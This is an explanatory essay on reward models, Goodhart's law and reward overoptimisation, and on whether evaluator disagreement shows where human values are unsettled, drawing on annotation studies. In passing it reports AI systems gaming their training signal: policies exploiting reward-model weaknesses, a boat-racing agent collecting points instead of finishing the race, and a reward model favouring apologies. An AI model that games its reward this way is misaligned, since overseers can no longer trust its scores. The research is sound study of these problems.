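# Evaluator disagreement as a measure of unsettled values

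## Reward models, optimisation and unsettled values

Evaluator disagreement is the degree to which evaluators judge the same outcome differently. The evaluators may be people or models trained on people's judgments. Some AI researchers treat such disagreement as a warning that a system has reached a case on which human judgment gives little guidance. The warning matters most for systems that optimise, meaning that they search many possible outputs or plans for the one that scores highest on some measure of what people value.

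The measure being optimised is nearly always a proxy for a goal that is too costly or difficult to measure directly. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of such a goal. Only a person who checks the response carefully can answer that question, so the company trains a model to predict the answer and optimises the prediction. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the danger: once people start aiming at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to track. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) retell a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, so the number of dead cobras was no longer a good measure of progress.

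### From comparisons to a score

For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

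The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects choices like this one to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 0 gives an even split. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

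The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same model. The formula also puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so each response scores higher than, lower than or the same as any other.

### Training against the score

Engineers then train a policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores. The standard objective is to maximise

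(average reward) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage began. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from the reference policy's, and τ sets the price of moving. If the policy confines itself to a class of responses that the reference policy produced one time in ten, and otherwise keeps their relative frequencies, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

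Best-of-n selection is a simpler method that needs no further training of the policy. The reference policy generates n responses, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats even when n is 60,000.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what happens as n, the number of draws, grows. A model can give three responses. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and acceptability of 0.4, but it gets the highest score because it has a superficial feature that the reward model rewards. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly. With a single draw, the average acceptability is 0.74. With the best of four draws, it rises to 0.84, mostly because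 the good common response is now chosen over the mediocre one when both appear. After that, the rare response appears in more and more of the batches and is selected every time it does. From nineteen draws on, selection does worse than taking a response at random, and with a hundred draws the average is 0.47.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern, which they call overoptimisation: raising a learned score past the point where true quality stops improving. It is also known as reward hacking. Because human labels were too expensive, they replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy models. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d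 is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The same problem occurs in newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to grade its answers against written criteria. Every twenty steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate benchmark. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Yang and colleagues rely on the scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias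 in either judge could not produce. They put no weight on the size of the gap, because the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

Adding comparisons increases the achievable gain in true reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that this gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. Using a larger KL budget than the comparisons support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

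### Why optimisers reach unfamiliar cases

If a score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, more selection would still produce better responses, though the highest-scoring ones would be slightly worse than their scores suggested. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed quality with normal or bounded noise. Their gold scores did fall, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation. They mainly blame what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for extreme scores leads to cases where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers longer than any that annotators judged.

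The optimiser searches for responses with high reward, so it will find strange responses that the reward model scores too high. It passes over those scored too low, which does little harm. Annotators have mostly compared ordinary responses, so few comparisons constrain the scores of strange ones.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that an AI that only picks the next song has to predict people's values over a narrow range of outcomes. An AI with superhuman abilities would have to predict them for unprecedented outcomes, where past cases provide the least evidence for statistical generalisation.

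One way to look for trouble in such regions is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task with different random seeds, data samples or starting weights. Suppose five reward models score one response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5. Both responses average 2, but the scores for the second vary much more. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so the scores must be shifted to a common zero before they can be compared. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

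### Unknown and unsettled values

In all of these experiments, the proxy's score can be checked against a right answer, because the gold model scores every response, however odd. Goodhart's law in its usual form also assumes a true goal to compare the measure with. That assumption can fail when people take the gold model's place. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the epistemic problem of finding out what people want from the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, and denies that human values define a unique target. A learned score can therefore be wrong about a value that people hold, or it can assign a number where they hold no determinate value.

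A value is settled if it gives a determinate verdict that informed reflection would not overturn, but a reward model can still get that verdict wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Presumably it is clear to nearly everyone that an apology alone does not improve an answer, and better data could correct the model. A value can be settled even when no data exist. De Font-Reaulx has never had occasion to show that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he does not want one. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want one either, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which almost everyone values.

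The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the argument that philosophers build on it. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be, so the two are not equal either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. He could have known exactly what each course would achieve and still have found neither better.

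The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this pattern. Suppose annotators who are forced to choose split evenly between the legal and the musical career, and again when the legal career pays slightly more. Under the formula, an even split means equal scores, so all three careers must have the same score. But the annotators also prefer the better-paid legal career to the original one, so its score must be higher. No set of scores can meet both conditions, and training will produce compromise scores that look like any others.

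Some philosophers deny that such cases are unsettled. They hold that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that people lack the knowledge to tell. On this view, which Wang describes as a minority position, every apparently unsettled value is only unknown. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, with borderline cases that more information would not decide. Derek Parfit thought the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts. Broome and Parfit explain it differently, but both allow that some comparisons have no verdict.

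Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, suggests why unsettled values should be common in extreme cases. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, but Latin American countries rank happiest when surveys ask about positive emotion. Two people who learned the word "happiness" from the same clear examples can agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, because the examples don't settle the question. Alexander thinks the same is true of moral views. Utilitarians, religious believers and believers in strict rules agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they recommend very different futures for an all-powerful civilisation. A single person can feel drawn to all of these views at once. He concedes that the difficulty arises only for those who think morality depends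 on people's own conceptions of it.

The strangeness of an outcome does not by itself unsettle people's values, though. De Font-Reaulx argues that people can predict one another's attitudes even to unprecedented catastrophes by tracing the outcome back to more basic things they care about. This works well for a catastrophe because it damages nearly all of those things. It helps much less when an outcome serves some of them at the expense of others, as Alexander's extreme futures do.

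Annotations don't show whether a value lies behind them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises preference datasets because they generally make annotators choose between two responses, without the option to call them incomparable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made one up on the spot. More or better evidence about what people think is the remedy when a value is unknown, but when it is unsettled, more answers of the same sort may only make the reward model more confident about something that nobody has decided.

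To stay where human judgment can guide it, an optimiser therefore needs some measure of familiarity, meaning how safely it can rely on existing human judgments for a given outcome. The KL penalty is a rough measure, because it tracks departures from what the reference policy usually does but ignores what anyone thinks of the result. One could instead measure how far an outcome differs physically from past states of the world, or how much evaluators disagree about it. Which of these better shows whether human judgment is a reliable guide to the outcome?

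## Why disagreement might measure familiarity better than distance

An optimiser could estimate familiarity from any of three quantities. Physical distance is how much the world after an action differs from a reference state, such as the world today. Rarity is how improbable an outcome is, given past data. The spread of verdicts is how much evaluators' judgments of the outcome differ.

The standard deviation is a simple measure of spread for numerical scores. In the earlier example of five reward models, the scores between 1.9 and 2.1 have a standard deviation of 0.06, and those between −1 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2.3. For yes-or-no verdicts, one measure is the chance that two randomly chosen evaluators disagree. If a share p of evaluators approve, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is 50 per cent for an even split and 18 per cent when nine in ten approve.

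### Distance and rarity depend on a choice of features

Physical distance is attractive because it seems to need nobody's opinion. AI safety researchers have used it in impact regularisers, which subtract a penalty for changing the world from the reward for doing a task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of these proposals in the form

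R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b),

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, b is a baseline state, d is the distance from the baseline to the actual state s, and λ sets the price of change. The penalty makes sense because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Lindner and colleagues regard it as a coarse approximation to what people want.

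The baseline is usually the state that would result if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. The baseline can also encourage an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

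The distance d is harder to choose. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers measuring changes to large objects such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies, but rejects the idea because people care much less about a planet's orbit than about human lives. Tracking finer detail doesn't help either, because almost any action leads to a vastly different world in the long run. For example, lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

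If every feature counts equally, any two different states of the world are equally far apart. Satosi Watanabe showed this in 1969 with what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. Three states can be divided into those that have a property and those that lack it in eight ways, so there are eight possible properties, including one that all three states have and one that none has. Any two of the states agree on exactly four of the eight, so all three are equally far apart. One change can be larger than another only if some properties count for more. Those could be physical properties, such as the energy used or the mass moved, but physics gives no reason to think that people care about them.

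Some impact regularisers therefore measure changes in what an agent could achieve. Attainable utility preservation, for example, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of goals before and after a change. But someone has to choose the goals, and Lindner and colleagues argue that current measures of this kind still need a notion of how valuable an impact is.

Using rarity does not avoid the choice, even though the data determine what is common. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows why. The usual method fits a probability density to past data and treats low-density points as unusual, but the density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose a warehouse holds cubic boxes with sides of up to one metre, and the density at side length x is 2x. A box with a 10 cm side has a density of 0.2 and a box with a 90 cm side has 1.8, so the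 small box counts as unusual. Describing the same boxes by volume divides each density by 3x², the rate at which volume grows with side length. The small box then has a density of 6.7 and the large one 0.74, so the large box counts as unusual. If one uses the area of a face instead, every box has the same density and none is unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh find that, with continuous data, a suitable change in how the data are described can give the points any densities one likes, even if the model of the data is perfect. They recommend stating openly what prior knowledge determines which cases count as anomalies. For an AI that has to stay where human judgment can guide it, that knowledge includes what people care about.

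### Four cases

Measuring distance and measuring disagreement often lead to the same warning. The choice between them depends on cases where people widely approve of a large change or disagree about a small one.

| | Evaluators mostly agree | Evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical change | Malaria is eliminated worldwide | All reachable matter becomes nervous tissue that feels euphoria |
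| Small physical change | A neighbour returns a lost dog | A company makes a software copy of one consenting person |

Eliminating malaria would change the lives of hundreds of millions of people, and nearly everyone would welcome it, but a penalty on physical change would still count against it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem for curing cancer and also describes a system that has to build a house with as little impact as possible. Living in the house would change a family's life, which counts as impact, so the system may build the house and then keep the family out.

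The software copy is physically tiny, a pattern of charges in a data centre. But people are likely to disagree about whether the copy is a person and whether the original's consent can bind it. An optimiser penalised only for physical distance could make a million such copies before the penalty became large.

A defender of distance could argue that the first digital person is an enormous change by any sensible metric. That may be right, but choosing such a metric requires already having decided that persons matter more than charges. In the malaria case, people who agree about ending the disease may still disagree about wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it, so evaluators need to know both a plan's outcome and how the plan achieves it.

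I chose none of these cases by sampling, of course, and four examples cannot show how often the measures part.

 If most large changes divide people and most small ones do not, distance will be a cheap and fairly good substitute for disagreement.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The proposal to use disagreement as a warning grew out of an older problem in machine learning. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the photos of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photos of American tanks on cloudy ones. The network had learned to detect brightness. A better system would detect that its examples fit both "tank type" and "brightness", and ask which was meant. Taylor and colleagues call this task inductive ambiguity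 identification.

One method they discuss is KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis still plausible given the data, and it classifies a new case only when all of them agree. For an American tank in bright sunshine, the two hypotheses conflict, so the learner outputs a symbol for "ambiguous" and a person supplies the label. Under certain conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and needs a person's label only a limited number of times.

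Efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the KWIK guarantee requires one hypothesis in the set to be correct. A correct hypothesis exists for tanks, even if the learner's set lacks it, but there may be none for unsettled values, and the person the learner asks may have no answer. Taylor and colleagues add that disagreement between hypotheses is only one way to represent ambiguity, and that another algorithm might detect ambiguity without comparing hypotheses.

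Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* applies a similar idea to morality. He compares moral systems to rail lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Everyday moral questions lie on the shared route, so people can follow different systems for a lifetime without noticing. Beyond everyday questions, the best outcome under one system may be abominable under another. A commenter, sconn, concluded that people should stick with things that at least a few moral systems agree are good.

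*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* accepts that extremes give some reason to expect moral disagreement, but replies that people have converged on much of morality even though modern life is already extreme compared with the environment in which humans evolved. It adds that human brains are very similar, and that people whose values conflict can negotiate or live differently. If this is right, the shared route may be much longer than Alexander's map suggests. That would strengthen the case for using disagreement rather than distance to measure familiarity, because more outcomes would be physically remote but still widely approved.

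Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, calls it "model splintering" when a concept that works in a simple model of the world becomes ambiguous in a richer one. Suppose an AI earns a reward for each "rube" it counts, and every rube so far has been a red cube, while everything else has been a blue egg. Counting red things and counting cubes give the same total. Then a red egg turns up, and these two ways of extending the old reward give different results. Armstrong proposes that an AI become more cautious the more its reward splinters in this way.

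Armstrong also faced a problem that affects any measure of disagreement. The rule "Count red things, except the one that arrives tomorrow" fits the past as perfectly as "Count red things" does. If such rules are allowed, every new case is ambiguous, even one exactly like the old ones. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" extensions of the reward, which have simple definitions, though he admits that "simple" is rather loosely defined. So measuring disagreement requires a judgment about which evaluators are reasonable, much as measuring distance requires one about which features matter. But reasonable evaluators already reflect what matters, so nobody has to list the important features in advance.

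Armstrong also distinguishes unknown preferences from unsettled ones. A red egg looks the same to the AI in both cases, so the AI cannot determine from the disagreement alone whether more human feedback would help.

### Steiner's relative version of Goodhart's law

Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* is the last post in the sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, which builds on Armstrong's work. Steiner denies that people have a single set of true values for an AI to find. A person is a physical system, and anyone who attributes values to it has to make choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. He thinks that even complete knowledge of someone's brain could leave several acceptable accounts of what that person wants.

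A reader of the first post objected that this shows only how hard good values are to infer, and that a best account might still exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and then judging an AI by it. That reply doesn't answer the objection, but much of his proposal holds even if the objection is correct.

Steiner's relative form of Goodhart's law compares one inferred model of a person's values with other reasonable models, rather than comparing a proxy with true values. Optimisation goes wrong when it produces a state of the world that scores very highly on one model but not on the others. He suggests that models of preferences have a limited domain of validity, just as Newtonian mechanics is reliable at ordinary speeds but fails near the speed of light. One can find the edge of that domain by building many models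 and seeing where they stop agreeing.

Steiner gives the example of ten models that predict how good a meal will be. Nine rate it 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that maximises the average will choose this meal over one that all ten models rate 9. To avoid this, he would give more weight to the low scores or subtract a penalty for the spread between scores.

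He concedes that if one model were true and the AI didn't know which, it should average the models, weighted by their probabilities. He justifies the penalty on the grounds that there is no true model. But disagreement can be a reason for caution either way. As he notes in reply to another comment, models fitted to the same data tend to agree near the data and diverge far from it. An optimiser that corrects for its tendency to pick overestimated options will therefore stay close to the data, even if true values exist.

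Steiner argues that "there is no indescribable heavenworld hiding out in the weird states" where the models diverge. He thinks human preference itself breaks down there, and that this is bad. Divergence alone does not establish this, since people might come to value a strange outcome after living with it. His case for avoiding these states rests partly on a preference about preferences. He does not want an AI to act on an extreme score from one model of him when other reasonable models give only confused results. People who like novelty more might not share that preference.

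### The argument in four premises

The case for measuring familiarity by disagreement comes down to this:

1. Familiarity matters because it shows whether people's values give a verdict on an outcome.
2. Where their values give a verdict, competent evaluators converge on it.
3. Where their values give no verdict, evaluators diverge.
4. Observers can detect the divergence.

It follows that an AI can use disagreement among evaluators to measure familiarity.

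Eliminating malaria is the best example in favor of tying familiarity to evaluators' verdicts. It would be unprecedented, but that gives nobody a reason to hesitate. However, evaluators judge a description of an outcome, and an unprecedented plan may turn out differently from its description. Steiner himself thinks the most common failures, especially in present-day AI, happen because people are wrong about what a system will do. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to score highly in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Evaluators would have agreed beforehand that a high score was good. Physical distance may capture some of this risk, since predictions become less reliable far from past experience.

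Ordinary life supports the claim that competent evaluators converge. De Font-Reaulx is confident, with good reason, that a stranger does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, and people make thousands of such predictions correctly. But the claim needs a test of competence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as whether evaluators know the facts and pay attention. If every dissenter counts as incompetent, the claim is true by definition and cannot help anyone detect an unsettled value. Even evaluators who pass such a test can disagree for reasons unrelated to unsettled values.

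Evaluators might disagree where their values give no verdict because, as Alexander's happiness example suggests, random differences in how each person learned a concept decide the answer once the shared examples run out. But evaluators who share an upbringing or a training set may lack those differences and fill the gap in the same way. Alexander also describes a person who feels pulled along every line at once. If everyone is torn in the same way and gives an outcome 5 out of 10, the spread is zero. To catch such cases, evaluators need the option of answering "I can't say", or an AI needs several models of each person.

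Divergence between models is at least easier to observe than their distance from true values, because one can compare models without knowing the right answer. But it covers only the evaluators included, so it doesn't show whether a point of view is missing. Comparing the scores also requires that they concern the same thing. One model of a person may describe the world in terms of whole evenings and another in terms of momentary sensations. Steiner lists comparing preferences across such different descriptions as an unsolved problem.

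The two middle premises fail in different ways. The AI is more cautious than it needs to be if evaluators disagree on settled matters, and it goes ahead when it should stop if they agree on unsettled ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible outcomes are unsettled, and evaluators disagree on 80 of those and on 90 of the 900 settled ones. They agree on the remaining 830, of which only 20, or 2.4 per cent, are unsettled. A random choice from the 830 would rarely be one of those 20, but an optimiser picks the outcome with the highest score, so it will choose an unsettled one every time if some of the 20 score highest.

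### When every option is unfamiliar

A discussion under Steiner's last post raises a problem for both measures. A commenter suggested that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in strange situations, "because what else can we do?" Steiner disagreed, saying he would not trust his own evaluations there, especially in situations chosen to make them go strange. He would rather have an AI that looks at such situations and then avoids them.

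The commenter agreed about situations chosen to confuse people, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. In those cases, an AI cannot avoid unfamiliar situations even by doing nothing, because the world is changing anyway.

Disagreement is a better guide than physical distance when every option involves a new technology. Distance favours the option that changes the world least, which may be the software copy rather than the malaria vaccine. Evaluators can still agree about the vaccine because it serves goals they already have. If they are divided over every option, the AI can use the spread to identify the least divisive one, but not to determine whether that option is familiar enough to act on. Someone would have to set a threshold, and a strict one has drawbacks. Steiner acknowledges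 that methods which keep an AI close to known conditions could disadvantage people who want to make "renovations to the galaxy".

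## What disagreement among people shows

If people's values don't settle whether an outcome is good, their judgments of it may well differ. An AI that measures disagreement has to infer the reverse, that values are unsettled because judgments differ, and this inference fails whenever people disagree for some other reason. People who disagree about chatbot answers usually do so for other reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators for each pair, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, they disagreed in 24 per cent. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

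Many of the disagreements were about small things. Zhang and colleagues read samples by hand and allowed each disagreement several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. These shares are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. But an AI that took every disagreement as a sign of unsettled values would become cautious about matters as minor as the length of a response.

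### Five causes of a split verdict

Suppose an AI system plans to replace a village clinic with a travelling van, and half of a panel approves. Some members may have clicked the wrong button. Some may have taken "approve" to mean "consider lawful" and others "consider wise". Some may expect the van every day and others once a month. Some may care most about how many patients are treated, and others about the frail people who live next to the clinic. Some may never have thought about rural medicine and picked an answer because the form required one.

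Careless error explains more disagreements than the raw labels suggest. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 cases, all chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. They explained every label, then checked their own explanations and one another's. The number of cases with more than one label fell after the first check and much further after the second, but some variation remained. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank had proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that come from real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers.

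People who read a question differently may give different answers without disagreeing. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports a study in which 20 Malaysians could accept as many responses to a prompt as they liked. For 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80 per cent, so the figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Still, people who accept two answers can appear to disagree when they have to choose one.

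*ToxiREX* (2026) measured the same effect by asking annotators of toxic comments about their apparent disagreements. The annotators had at first given identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked where another annotator's answer and their own were both correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpreting the comment differently.

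Differences in factual belief are harder to find in the data, because annotators rarely record what they believe. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had people check training comparisons, then measured how much the resulting reward model improved on standard tests. The average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. Annotators with these aids presumably judged better because they knew more, though the experiment didn't measure how often they disagreed.

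Disagreement among evaluators can reflect opposed values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes the split to their different clinical frameworks. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful various prompts are, and found that predictions tailored to each rater were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. Tailoring would not help if raters differed only at random, so part of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between them.

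| Cause of the split | What happens when people answer again | A further test | Are values unsettled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Most slips disappear | Annotators check their own and others' answers | No |
| Different readings | Each person repeats the same answer | State the intended meaning | Not on this evidence |
| Different facts believed | Each person repeats the same answer | Supply the facts | Not on this evidence |
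| Opposed values | Each person repeats the same answer | Supply both the meaning and the facts | Not for each person, but perhaps for the group |
| No formed view | Answers change | Offer "I can't say" and time to reflect | Possibly, though a view may still form |

### Two firm camps or a hundred coin tosses

Two groups of 100 people can both split about 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question for different reasons. In the first group, 50 people always answer yes and 50 always answer no. In the second, everyone answers by tossing a coin. The spread of verdicts is the same in both groups, and two people picked at random disagree about half the time. Asking again distinguishes the groups, because nobody in the first changes their answer, while about 50 people in the second do, even though the total stays close to 50 to 50.

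Real groups are less uniform. If a share c of people toss coins and the rest have firm views, a share c/2 will change their answers between two rounds. A change rate of 10 per cent could therefore mean that 20 per cent are tossing coins, or that everyone has a firm view and slips about 5.3 per cent of the time, because 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 is about 0.10. Ten rounds would separate these explanations. In a group of 100 with 20 coin-tossers, 80 people would never change and 20 would give thoroughly mixed answers. If everyone had a firm view and slipped occasionally, about 58 people would never change, and nearly everyone else would give one, two or three stray answers.

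In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this test. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some cases up to twenty times over two weeks. In one case, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The 52 participants in the analysis chose A 52.9 per cent of the time and B 47.1 per cent.

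On average, people gave their own more common answer 86.4 per cent of the time. Someone answering by coin toss would score about 60 per cent, because whichever answer they happened to give more often would count as their more common one. The mean and spread of these scores imply that two answers from the same person differed about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for answers from two different people. So most of the split came from lasting differences between people, but a substantial part came from individuals changing their answers. On cases where almost everyone chose the same patient, individuals were about 99 per cent consistent.

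Haste doesn't explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1, in the case above). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient. People changed their answers more when the two patients scored similarly under those weights, which fits being torn better than not paying attention.

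In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that 404 people changed their answers to repeated kidney cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which. Changes should count as progress towards a settled view only if people were working out what mattered to them.

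Political scientists have argued about unstable survey answers since 1964, when Philip Converse divided the public into people who hold opinions and people who answer more or less at random. Hill (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse’s “Black-and-White” Model of Response Stability*, used four surveys of Swiss citizens' support for reducing pollution and found that people whose answers changed seemed ambivalent rather than random. Agerberg and Christensen, in *Beyond Black and White*, also argue that answers are unstable because people are uncertain what they think, and they designed a survey that lets respondents express this uncertainty. Ambivalent people have reasons on both sides, so their changing answers are better evidence of an unsettled value than random answers are.

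Stable opinions can be mistaken for settled values. Dias finds that stable political opinions are not much more likely than unstable ones to reflect people's values, and may come from copying a party's position. One side of a disagreement can therefore hold its position firmly out of loyalty.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the logic of repeated questioning to the data that train reward models. They sort answers by how much each reveals about a person's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the person has no opinion and answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference reveals a little. The person assembles it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per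 cent mortality rate. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what the person does. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers answers from people who misunderstood the task or didn't read the response.

Ghafouri and colleagues first used PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20 per cent) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs. The overall figure is lower because annotators with many pairs, who count for more in it, were more consistent.

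They then kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them by hand:

- 25 were non-attitudes. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- 14 were constructed preferences. A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
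- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as a rating of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt. The same annotator had also given it a 1.
- 1 was a genuine preference that had not yet become firm. An annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a statement about people who lead insurrections.

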